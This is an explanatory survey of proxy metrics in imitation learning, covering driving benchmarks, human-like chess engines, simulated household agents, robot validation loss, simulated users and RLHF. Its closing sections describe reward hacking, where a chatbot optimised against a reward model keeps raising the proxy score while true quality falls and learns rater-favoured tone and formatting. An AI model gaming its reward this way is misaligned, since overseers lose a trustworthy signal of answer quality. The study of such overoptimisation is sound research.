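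This result is hard to reconcile with *LaWanle*, where the NAVSIM score did not predict which models could turn. One difference is that Wang and colleagues' eight models scored from 83.4 to 93.5 on the original version of NAVSIM, while the four in *LaWanle* were within about three points of each other on the newer version. A metric can separate weak models from strong ones and still be useless for ranking the strong ones. NAVSIM never tested recovery inside a junction, so this part of the gap between scores and driving ability did not depend on optimisation. Neither study tested whether competition for high NAVSIM scores has widened the gap.

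Closed-loop scores can mislead too. The garage model and WA-JEPA both scored 0.46 overall on HUGSIM, but the garage model passed 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passed 68%. On Odyssey, Gao and colleagues' own model passed all 12 turns with its original controller but only 6 with a different one. Models also did best on the simulator that their developers had trained them on or reported results for, passing an average of 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two. Some developers may have chosen the version of their model that scored highest on that simulator, which would make the closed-loop score a proxy objective as well. Gao and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate for each manoeuvre beside the overall score.

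## Chess programs trained to play like people

Chess avoids several difficulties of testing a driving model. Both players see the whole board, the rules limit each move to a short list of options, and websites record every move and how long it took. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) reports that people played more than a billion games online in 2019.

Chess programs, called engines, have been stronger than any person since about 2005, so lack of skill doesn't explain why an engine plays unlike people. Researchers can study imitation at any level because every online player has a rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Most of the games used in this research come from Lichess, a free website where the average rating is about 1500 and one player in ten is rated above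 2000.

### Predicting the next move

The standard metric is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the program's top-ranked move is the one the person played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested programs on 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. They left out each player's first five moves, which many people know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

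Chess sites usually weaken an engine by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. That gives people a chance of winning, but it doesn't make the engine play like them, even when the engine loses as often as a weak player. Versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, reached 46%, but no version of it was much better at predicting one level of player than another.

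Maia uses the same type of network as Leela but was trained to predict moves in human games. The researchers built nine models, one for each rating band, and trained each on 12 million games. Accuracy ranged from 46%, when the model trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, to just over 52%. Each model did best on players at or near its own level. This result surprised Maia's developers at CSSLab (2020), because it would have been impossible if weaker players just played good moves mixed with random blunders. Even when a person made a terrible mistake, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time.

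Accuracy has risen slowly since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a shared set of 884,049 positions, the original Maias match 51.6% of human moves and Maia-3 matches 57.1%, the best result so far.

Models that predict moves accurately within each rating band can still be inconsistent across bands. The original Maia models, one for each of nine bands, might predict that players find a move at one level, miss it at the next and find it again at the one after. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) measured how often the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating. It did so in only 1% of positions with the nine separate models, and in 27% with Maia-2, a single model that covers all levels.

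### The likeliest move and a human choice

Move-matching accuracy favours a program that never varies, as counting matches did with the tea drinker in the first section. Suppose that in some position, players at a given level choose a good move 60% of the time and a blunder 40% of the time. A program that always plays the good move matches 60% of their choices. A program that plays each move as often as the players do imitates them perfectly but matches only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so the metric ranks it lower.

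The same is true for any number of moves. Let people play move 1 with probability p₁, move 2 with probability p₂, and so on, and let p_max be the largest of these. Each p² is at most p_max × p, so the perfect imitator's accuracy is

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ² ≤ p_max × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) = p_max

The right-hand side is the accuracy of always playing the most popular move. The two sides are equal only if all the moves people choose are equally popular. Otherwise, even a program that matches the human probabilities exactly can raise its score by always playing the most popular move instead.

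The difference grows over a game. If ten such positions come up and the choices are independent, a person avoids all ten blunders only 0.6% of the time, while the program always does. Its play is as untypical as the repetitive text a language model produces when it always picks the most likely words. Always playing the most likely move can also make a program worse than people, because it blunders every time in a position where 60% of players do.

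Accuracy has this flaw even before anyone optimises for it, so it was never a valid measure of whether a program varies its moves as people do. It better measures how much a model has learned about human choices, and Maia's lead over Stockfish is real evidence of such learning. The highest possible score is the average of p_max over all positions, but its value is unknown because most positions occur only once and researchers can't observe p_max directly. CSSLab adds that even the same person might choose a different move on seeing a position again.

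### Scoring probabilities

Log-likelihood does not reward a model for always choosing the same move in a position, because a model scores best when its probabilities match people's. Tang and colleagues therefore report perplexity, which is derived from log-likelihood, alongside accuracy. Maia-2 lowered perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely moves.

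A good score on single moves doesn't guarantee realistic games. Suppose players blunder on 1% of their moves and a model that samples its moves blunders on 2%. This error adds only about 0.003 nats per move to the model's loss, which would raise a perplexity of 4.07 to 4.08. But over 40 moves, the chance of at least one blunder is 55% for the model and 33% for the players, which would change the results of many games.

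A model can also score well on log-likelihood without playing consistently. Suppose 60% of players always see a certain kind of threat and 40% never do. If ten such threats arise in a game, each player spots all of them or none. A model that sees only the current position and the players' ratings, as Maia-2 does, gets its best log-likelihood by giving the right reply a 60% probability each time. If it plays by sampling from these probabilities, it will usually spot about six of the ten threats, which none of these players would do.

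A model that gave moves exactly the right probabilities, given everything earlier in the game, would also reproduce whole games. Maia-3 takes a step toward this by using the seven previous positions as input. But the tests, like open-loop driving tests, still use situations that people reached, and a model's own mistakes can lead it to positions that people rarely reach.

### How strong the copies are

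Maia plays its top-ranked move, so the 60/40 example suggests that it should be stronger than the players it copies. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version is. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. More exactly, the committee votes on each move, so it plays a mistake only if that mistake is the most popular choice.

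The lower-level Maia bots have had higher ratings on Lichess than the players they imitate, but the highest-level bot has had a lower one. Maia 1100 has had a rating of 1432 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and ratings of 1513 and 1582 in slower games. Maia 1500 has had a rating of 1662. Maia 1900 has had a blitz rating of only 1686, over 200 points below the players it imitates. The players behind the highest and lowest models are 800 points apart, but the two bots' blitz ratings differ by only 254. These ratings come from different dates and fluctuate, but probably not by enough to explain so large a difference.

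Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe the same pattern in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Two opposing effects plausibly explain it. Choosing the most popular move removes many individual mistakes, which helps most at levels where players make a lot of them. But Maia doesn't look ahead, which is a greater disadvantage at higher levels because strong players look further ahead than weak ones.

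In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model on human games, and it sometimes outplayed every player in its data. They prove that lowering the model's temperature, which makes it choose its most likely moves more often, can produce this effect by acting as a vote among the players it learned from.

A model that plays a weak player's moves may still have information the player lacks. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, in Maia-2's internal calculations. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever rating the model was imitating. In positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones, retraining only its final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%, which suggests that the model had represented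 much of what it needed but had not used it. A teacher using Maia-2 as a stand-in for a beginner could therefore learn which mistakes to expect, but not necessarily why beginners make them.

### Thinking time, resignation and strength

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a model trained on 91 million blitz games. Allie treats each game as a sequence of moves, the way a language model treats text. Besides imitating human moves, it predicts how long a person would think and who will win, and it can resign. Its top choice matches 55.7% of human moves.

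Allie's predicted thinking times correlate at 0.70 with people's, but they tend to be too short when people think for a long time. Its training on time used squared error, which favors predicting the average. If people in some position take 2 seconds half the time and 20 seconds the other half, the best prediction is 11 seconds, which nobody takes. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people did, and in 0.1% of those where people played on. With about 49 test positions per game, the 0.1% rate amounts to roughly one unwarranted resignation every 20 games.

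Zhang and colleagues then put four versions of Allie and a set of Maias on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them. The sampling version chose moves at random according to Allie's probabilities for a player of the opponent's rating. The greedy version always played the most probable move for a player rated 2500. The other two added search, playing out possible continuations and favouring moves that led to good positions. One searched equally at every move, and the other searched more where it predicted a person would think longer.

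The researchers grouped opponents into 200-point bands and compared each program's performance with the average rating of its opponents.

| Version | Average gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest band | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, equal search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
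| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

The sampling version worked well against weaker players but fell far short against experts. The greedy version was much too strong for beginners, but it was also imitating a 2500-rated player throughout, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of greedy play. Against experts, the greedy version performed 240 points below its opponents even without randomly chosen blunders, so random choice can't be the only reason the sampling version was too weak.

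Move-matching accuracy barely reflects these differences. Adaptive search raised it from 55.7% to 55.9%, while performance against 2500-rated players rose by almost 400 points. Equal search also matched 55.9% of moves but was 210 points weaker than adaptive search against the same players. The 55.7% counts Allie's top choices, but the sampling version often plays other moves, so the figure doesn't describe how that version plays.

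An average rating gap of 49 points does not prove that a program plays like a human, since a weakened engine can also have the right rating. In a survey after the games, 28.9% of players strongly agreed that Allie was human-like, compared with 24.8% for Maia. All of them knew they were playing a program. Players often complained about blunders late in the game, although Allie predicted late moves best. Both could be true, since a single strange blunder barely changes average accuracy but is easy for an opponent to notice.

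### Copying one player

Players of the same strength can have very different styles. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette adapted Maia-2 to imitate 16 champions, including Fischer, Tal and Kasparov. For each champion, they added a small set of adjustable numbers to the model and trained only those numbers on the champion's games. They also tested a version with search.

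The measure of style compares collections of moves. A program represents each move as a point on a two-dimensional map, based on the board before and after it, then divides the map into 225 cells and calculates the share of moves in each. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the model's shares are from the champion's. It is the mean KL divergence of each set of shares from the average of the two, and ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap.

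| | Move-matching accuracy | Divergence from the champion's games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Trained on the champion | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Trained on the champion, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| Champion's other games | – | 0.046 |

Search made the model much worse at predicting moves but brought its overall style closer to the champion's. This is possible because the style measure pools moves from many positions. For example, a player might find the good move in six of ten similar positions and blunder in the other four. A program that blunders only in four of the six positions where the player did well has the same overall record, but matches the player's moves in just two of the ten.

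The improvement in style is weak evidence that the model copies its champion well. With search, the average divergence between model and champion was 0.101, the same as between the two most similar champions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may only have spread the model's moves more evenly over the map. The versions without search always played their top move, which probably made them less varied than any person. Sampling moves from the model without search would test whether variety alone lowers the divergence, but the study did not do this.

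Other measures track more recognisable habits. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, counts early queen trades, pawn moves and castling on each side in games a program plays itself. These counts are easy to interpret, but a program could match all of a player's counts and still choose its moves in a way that player never would.

### Why search helps some copies and harms others

Jacob and colleagues found that search can improve move prediction. Their method looks for the policy that maximises

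expected result − λ × KL divergence from the human model

A large λ keeps the program close to the human model, and a small one lets it pursue the best result. A setting called c controls λ, with higher values giving a stronger tie. Searching 50 continuations per move gave these accuracies on players at each model's own level:

| Setting | Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 53.2% |
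| c = 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% |

Search helped most with stronger players, but tying it too weakly to the human model made the results worse. Once the probabilities were adjusted, search also improved log-likelihood, so the benefit was not limited to the top choice of move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier found that search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, possibly because their settings were unsuitable.

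A weaker tie could also explain the champions' result, but the weakening seems too small to account for it. Sogliuzzo and colleagues used c = 1.5 with 100 continuations. Zhang and colleagues give λ as proportional to c divided by the square root of the number of continuations, so this is equivalent to c of about 1.06 with 50 continuations. In Jacob and colleagues' results, Maia 1100 lost less than two points at c = 1 and Maia 1900 improved, while the champions' models lost 19 points.

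The champions' strength is also an unlikely cause, because search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5% when Jacob and colleagues tested it on professional games of Go. But their Go network had learned from professional games, whereas Maia-2 learned to judge positions from online games and puts everyone rated above 2000 into one group. Maia-2 matched only 45% of the champions' moves, compared with about 54% of strong online players' moves. Search relies on the model's judgement of who is winning, so poor judgement of the champions' positions could have led it away from their moves. A difference in how the two teams programmed the search could also be the cause.

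More recent work supports the idea that search helps when a model learns how much weight to give it. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using Stockfish's evaluations of 16 likely moves. For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For those rated between 2500 and 2800, log-likelihood improved by less than 1%.

Carlson first had to remove engines from the human data. Before this filtering, at least 76% of the data for players rated above 3000 came from bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. If they had stayed in the data, a model could have scored well on "human" moves by predicting engine moves.

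## Agents that imitate people in a virtual house

Most everyday requests, unlike chess, have no fixed rules or undisputed result. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied such requests by having people give each other small household tasks in a simulated home, then training agents to imitate those people. Newer agents are far more capable, but the experiments are still useful because the researchers evaluated their agents in four ways and compared the results.

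### Tasks set in words

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2020) describes the first experiments, which took place in the Playroom, a 3D simulation of rooms with furniture and toys. In each episode, one person, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around and typed an instruction. A second person, the solver, carried it out. Episodes lasted up to two minutes, and the researchers recorded 610,608 of them, containing 320,144 different instructions.

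In one episode, the setter asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table, probably meaning a red aeroplane. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table, and the researchers counted this as a success. A program that checked for the aeroplane would have marked it as a failure.

The intended objective was an agent that interacts usefully with people. The researchers did not try to write a formula for "useful" because its meaning is ambiguous and depends on who is judging. Setters could also ask for almost anything, so nobody could program a check for every instruction in advance. Even "lift" is hard to define, since a minimum height that suits a teddy bear may not suit a table.

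Having people judge the agent's behaviour instead is a slow way to teach an agent that can't yet do anything. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a judge has to watch about that many to see one success, and a long run of identical failures gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. The team therefore used imitation to make agents fairly competent first, then human feedback to improve them later.

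A second set of experiments ran five-minute episodes in the Playhouse, which has several rooms. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues report that their agent, MIA, succeeded in over 70% of live interactions with people, about three quarters of the human solvers' success rate.

### Why log probability misleads

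The agents learned largely by behavioural cloning, so an obvious way to evaluate them was to measure the log probability they assigned to human actions in recordings held back from training. But people in the Playhouse data were idle for an average of 69% of the time, so a policy that never acted would match them on roughly that share of steps.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) point out that log probability gives each of these null actions the same weight as a grasp, although a single grasp may decide whether the task succeeds. They compare this to a T-shaped maze, where the only choice that matters is which way to turn at the junction.

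Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps. On 999 of them, the person does something routine, such as standing still, and an agent can deviate slightly without harm. On the remaining step, the person grasps the right toy, and the agent fails the task unless it does the same. Agent A assigns a probability of 99% to each routine action and 1% to the grasp. Agent B assigns 98% to each routine action and 90% to the grasp.

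Agent A: 999 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 ≈ −10.0 − 4.6 = −14.6

Agent B: 999 × ln 0.98 + ln 0.90 ≈ −20.2 − 0.1 = −20.3

Agent A scores better than agent B but completes the task 1% of the time, compared with 90% for agent B. Agent A's probability for the grasp would have to fall to about 1 in 28,000 for the two scores to be equal.

An agent that copied people perfectly would still get the best log probability on average, but real agents are imperfect, and they can improve their score more by predicting idleness slightly better than by learning when to grasp.

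The team's results fit this explanation. In the Playroom, agents trained partly by a second method, GAIL, predicted people's movements worse than agents trained without it, but completed more tasks. The GAIL agents chose actions 15 times a second, while agents trained without GAIL worked better at 30, which may explain part of the gap in prediction. In the Playhouse, some changes to the network improved log probability but made the agent worse. Engineers often stop training when the loss on held-back data is lowest, to prevent a model from memorising its training examples. Agents that the team stopped at this point always did worse with people than agents trained for longer.

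### Rewarding an agent for resembling people

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. The agent acts, and a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish its behaviour from recorded human behaviour. The classifier's output becomes the agent's reward, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase that reward. The classifier then trains on the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

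If D is the probability the classifier gives that a piece of behaviour came from a person, the reward is

reward = −ln(1 − D)

This is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. For the best possible classifier, D depends on how often people and the agent reach a given situation:

D = people's frequency / (people's frequency + agent's frequency)

If people reach a situation three times as often as the agent, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the agent reaches it three times as often as people, D is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The agent therefore earns more reward by spending more time in situations that people reach more often than it does. Ideally, the frequencies end up matching and D is 0.5 everywhere. As with DAgger, the agent also trains on situations it has reached by itself, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

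The Playroom classifier received short image sequences and the instruction. It did not receive the agent's actions, because the team used behavioural cloning to match those.

A classifier with so much visual input can find many irrelevant ways to tell people from agents. For example, it could memorise that a patch of pixels in one human recording was a particular shade of pink, and ignore what the solver was doing. The pneumonia classifier learned the same kind of shortcut, but here the classifier's output is the agent's reward, so the agent would learn little about the task.

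To make this less likely, the researchers randomly cropped, rotated and shifted the classifier's images. They also gave it an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective: deciding whether a set of images and an instruction came from the same episode. The agent had a similar loss, and another for recognising which coloured objects were in view.

In one episode, the setter asked the agent to put a white robot on the bed. The reward rose when the agent found the robot and again when it put the robot down. The reward was lower when the researchers reran the classifier on the same episode with a different colour in the instruction, so the classifier's output depended on the task, at least in this episode.

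The team compared training methods on a simpler task, in which an agent had to put a named object on the bed. The training data contained 40,498 successful human episodes. A program checked which object ended up on the bed, but the team used this check only for evaluation.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| GAIL and auxiliary losses | No improvement on an untrained agent |
| Behavioural cloning | Put objects on the bed, apparently at random |
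| Behavioural cloning and GAIL | Reasonable |
| Behavioural cloning and auxiliary losses | About the same or better |
| All three | Best |

GAIL probably failed without cloning because an untrained agent behaves so unlike a person that D is close to zero whatever it does. If one action raises D from 0.001 to 0.002, the reward rises by only about 0.001, too little to guide learning. Cloning brings the agent close enough to human behaviour for the rewards to differ noticeably.

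The same order held for the full range of Playroom instructions. People who watched videos of the agents judged that cloning alone succeeded in 20% of episodes. Auxiliary losses raised this to 37%, and adding GAIL raised it to 47%. The best agent, which reached 57%, also used GAIL, but in half of its practice episodes it followed recorded human setters instead of an agent that was still learning to give instructions. Human solvers succeeded more than 90% of the time.

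GAIL helped, but the team did not use it for MIA. MIA, trained on the Playroom data, scored 20% higher on scripted tasks than the earlier cloned agent, even though that agent's training had used extra information from the simulator. The team did not report a comparison with the GAIL agents, so it is unclear how much GAIL would have added to MIA.

### Four ways to evaluate the agents

Live interaction is the closest of the four evaluations to the intended objective. A person gives the agent instructions, and people judge whether it succeeds. By 2022 the team was using about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or roughly 180 hours of play. People tended to give somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which made those agents look better than they were.

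Scripted tasks are easier to run. The researchers write a fixed instruction, such as "Put the X near the Y", and a program checks the result. But each check takes a lot of work to write and can still be wrong. An agent that correctly called an object "sky blue" could lose the point if the program accepted only "blue". Correcting the scoring rule for counting tasks changed scores by up to 30%. Even people did not score perfectly on the Playroom's scripted tasks, partly because their idea of success did not always match the program's criteria.

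The team designed the Standardised Test Suite (STS) as a compromise between the two. They chose 160 situations from recordings of two people interacting, ten in each of 16 categories. For each situation, a program replays the recording up to a certain moment, such as just after the setter has given an instruction, and then the agent takes over as the solver. The agent tries each situation ten times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. People then watch the videos, which they can skip through, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

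Abramson and colleagues compared how each cheaper method ranked their agents with how live interaction ranked them:

| Evaluation | Rank correlation with live interaction | Human effort for each new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.46 | None |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | None once the checks are written |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | Less than a sixth of the hours for live interaction |

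The reported significance levels imply only about 19 agents, so these figures are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.76 for log probability and 0.56 to 0.92 for the STS. The STS is probably a better guide than log probability, but its lead over scripted tasks could be due to chance. Some of its agreement with live interaction also comes from how it was made, because both rely on human judges and the researchers based many of the STS categories on the prompts they used in live tests.

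The judges also made mistakes. On reference episodes with known answers, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) was close to 90%. If they misjudged 10% of both successes and failures, agents that really succeeded 60% and 80% of the time would score 58% and 74%. The agents would still be ranked correctly, but the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 16.

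Human players averaged only about 73% on the STS. To find out why, the researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that judges had marked as failures. They attributed 59 to the players, who often ran out of time or never tried the task. They attributed the other 41 to the judging: 11 were plain mistakes, 15 involved overly strict standards and 15 were ambiguous. Some agents reached the human average, but that is well below the scores of expert players, which are close to 100%.

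The STS soon became a proxy objective as well. The team used it to evaluate over 500 agents and raised the best score by 24%. The best agent was too large to run in real time, so nobody could directly check whether the STS still agreed with live interaction for that agent. The researchers also suggest choosing situations for the suite by how well they reproduce live rankings. This would improve the correlation between STS and live results for the agents used to choose the situations, but possibly not for later agents.

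Of the four metrics, only log probability measures resemblance to people, since the others measure whether the agent did what the setter asked. Questionnaires and Turing tests can also measure how human-like an agent is, but Gavenski and colleagues found that they have become less common in imitation learning because they are expensive.

### Why the evaluations seemed to agree in 2020

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that its evaluation methods, from simple automatic ones to live interaction, generally produced similar rankings of the agents. This finding seems to conflict with the correlations of 0.46 and 0.64 that the same team published two years later.

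The agreement between metrics in 2020 was mainly between scripted tasks, ratings of videos and live interaction. The team already called log probability an unreliable guide to how well agents performed tasks. The agents also differed so much in ability that almost any sensible metric would rank them correctly. Those that could not see or could not receive language succeeded as solvers less than 5% of the time, while the best agent succeeded 57% of the time.

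By 2022 the team was comparing many variants of MIA, and several of the better ones had nearly the same log probability. The team could still use log probability and scripted tasks to identify a particularly bad agent, but these measures were too noisy for choosing between good ones. The leading driving models on NAVSIM were similarly hard to rank.

A metric can rank agents well despite being poor on individual episodes. In 2020, the team trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. On the best agent's episodes, its balanced accuracy was 62%, where guessing gives 50% and human judges averaged about 90%. Yet across a wide range of agents, its predicted success rates followed the real ones closely, with an R² of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect fit).

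### Later evidence from robots

Recent experiments with real robots confirm that average prediction error can be a poor guide to a robot's success, and show more precisely why. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of model to pick up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling then compared each model's error on 25 human demonstrations held back from training with the results of 930 attempts by the robot.

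Within each type of model, lower error went with more success, but only because both improved with more training data, so the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well. Across types, ranking the models by error almost reversed their ranking by success. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

In 96% of its attempts, this model never moved the arm. The person in the demonstrations always moved eventually, so this failure can't appear in a test on recordings. The recordings did include the pause before each person began, when the correct prediction was to stay still. Cowling removed these pauses from the training data, and the success rate rose from 5% to 49%. The model had therefore learned to stay idle from these null actions, which also distorted the score.

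For SmolVLA, another of the models, error predicted success well once the arm had started moving. The correlation across its versions was −0.81, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. These results come from one task in one laboratory, where the lighting was dimmer in the tests than in the demonstrations. The error also covered different lengths of time for most of the models, which could explain part of the reversed ranking.

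If routine actions outweigh decisive ones in a metric, one remedy is to score only the decisive ones. In the example of agents A and B, counting only the grasp gives −4.6 and −0.1, which ranks them correctly. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 27 versions of robot models in simulation. An AI agent watched each demonstration and marked the parts where precision mattered, such as grasping a bottle, and the metric ignored the rest. The rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87.

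The improvement was largest among models trained on different amounts of data, which the ordinary error had ranked almost backwards. Some of the overall gain may come from other changes, since the new metric also allows for small differences in timing and reproduces how the robot combines successive predictions. The new metric was less reliable for tasks missing from the training data, where its correlation was −0.69, though this was still stronger than the ordinary error's −0.36. Huang and colleagues do not propose it as a replacement for tests on real robots.

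Better weighting also doesn't help when there are several right answers. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps and websites, gives an example of two agents making one decision. The first picks the recorded action 20% of the time, another valid action 70% and a wrong one 10%. The second picks the recorded action 40% of the time, the other valid action 10% and a wrong one 50%. The second agent scores twice as high for matching the recording, but its real success rate is 50%, compared with 90% for the first.

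### Replacing the person with a model

The STS also can't test a conversation, or a task in which the agent hands something to the setter, because the setter stops responding when the agent takes over. Many newer evaluations have a language model play the person, which allows a full interaction without paying anyone to take part.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such simulated users behave like people. It used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes flight bookings or handles orders. The study compared 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks with 31 language models in the same role.

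The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The models tested included GPT-5.1 and older systems, so current ones may do better, but more capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

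τ-bench also has a scripted check, which tests whether the database ends up in the right state. Its results had little connection with how people rated the quality of the interaction. The check may still be a good measure of whether the agent completed the transaction, but it reveals little about whether a customer would want to use the agent again.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which could easily reverse the ranking of two similar agents.

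Researchers have begun to test the simulators themselves, but these tests can miss serious faults. In one experiment in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), the researchers altered a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three sets of tests they tried detected the bias.

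## Human ratings as the objective for chatbots

DeepMind's household agents learned mainly by imitation, and the team used people's judgements mostly to evaluate them. Chatbot developers also use such judgements for training. A program can check whether code runs, but nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or tactful advice. People can still say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these preferences into a reward and is the main attempt so far to optimise qualities that nobody can define.

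### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers first train it to imitate good example answers, which is behavioural cloning. The model then writes several answers to the same request, and a person compares two of them and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.

Next, they train a reward model to predict the choices. This is usually a language model altered to produce a single score for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard version, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn two scores into a probability:

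probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If a person chooses B, the training program adjusts the parameters to narrow the gap. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

In the last step, the chatbot answers new requests and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. The reward model can score millions of answers, which would take human raters years.

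RLHF relies on two proxies. It uses human ratings as a proxy for the quality of an answer, and a reward model's scores as a proxy for those ratings. The reward model can give a high score to an answer that people would rate poorly, and people can rate a wrong answer highly. Collecting more ratings helps reduce the reward model's errors, but not errors that the raters share.

A single score also hides disagreement between raters. Suppose 60% of people prefer gentle criticism of their writing and 40% prefer blunt criticism. The reward model learns to score gentle criticism about 0.4 points higher, since ln(0.6 / 0.4) is 0.41. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would be gentle with everyone. Wang and colleagues add that features raters often liked, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, are easy for a reward model to learn and for a chatbot to produce.

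### Overoptimising a reward model

To find out how long a reward model stays reliable, researchers have to compare its scores with people's judgements throughout the optimisation, which takes a great many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these ratings by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used 100,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train and test smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true quality of the chatbot's answers.

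They optimised for the proxy score using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the chatbot's parameters. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence of the optimised chatbot from the original one. Best-of-n has an exact formula for this. An answer that outscores a share u of the chatbot's usual answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely. With n = 64, the very best answers become 64 times as likely, while an answer that outscores 90% of the others becomes about 12 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n selects gives

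KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1) / n

For best-of-64, the divergence is ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats. It grows slowly with the number of answers, to 5.9 nats for 1,000 and 10 nats for 60,000.

With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

A higher α means quality improves faster as optimisation begins, and a higher β means the gains fade sooner. Both numbers depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

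For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). The following example uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25. A gold score of 0 is the original chatbot's average.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

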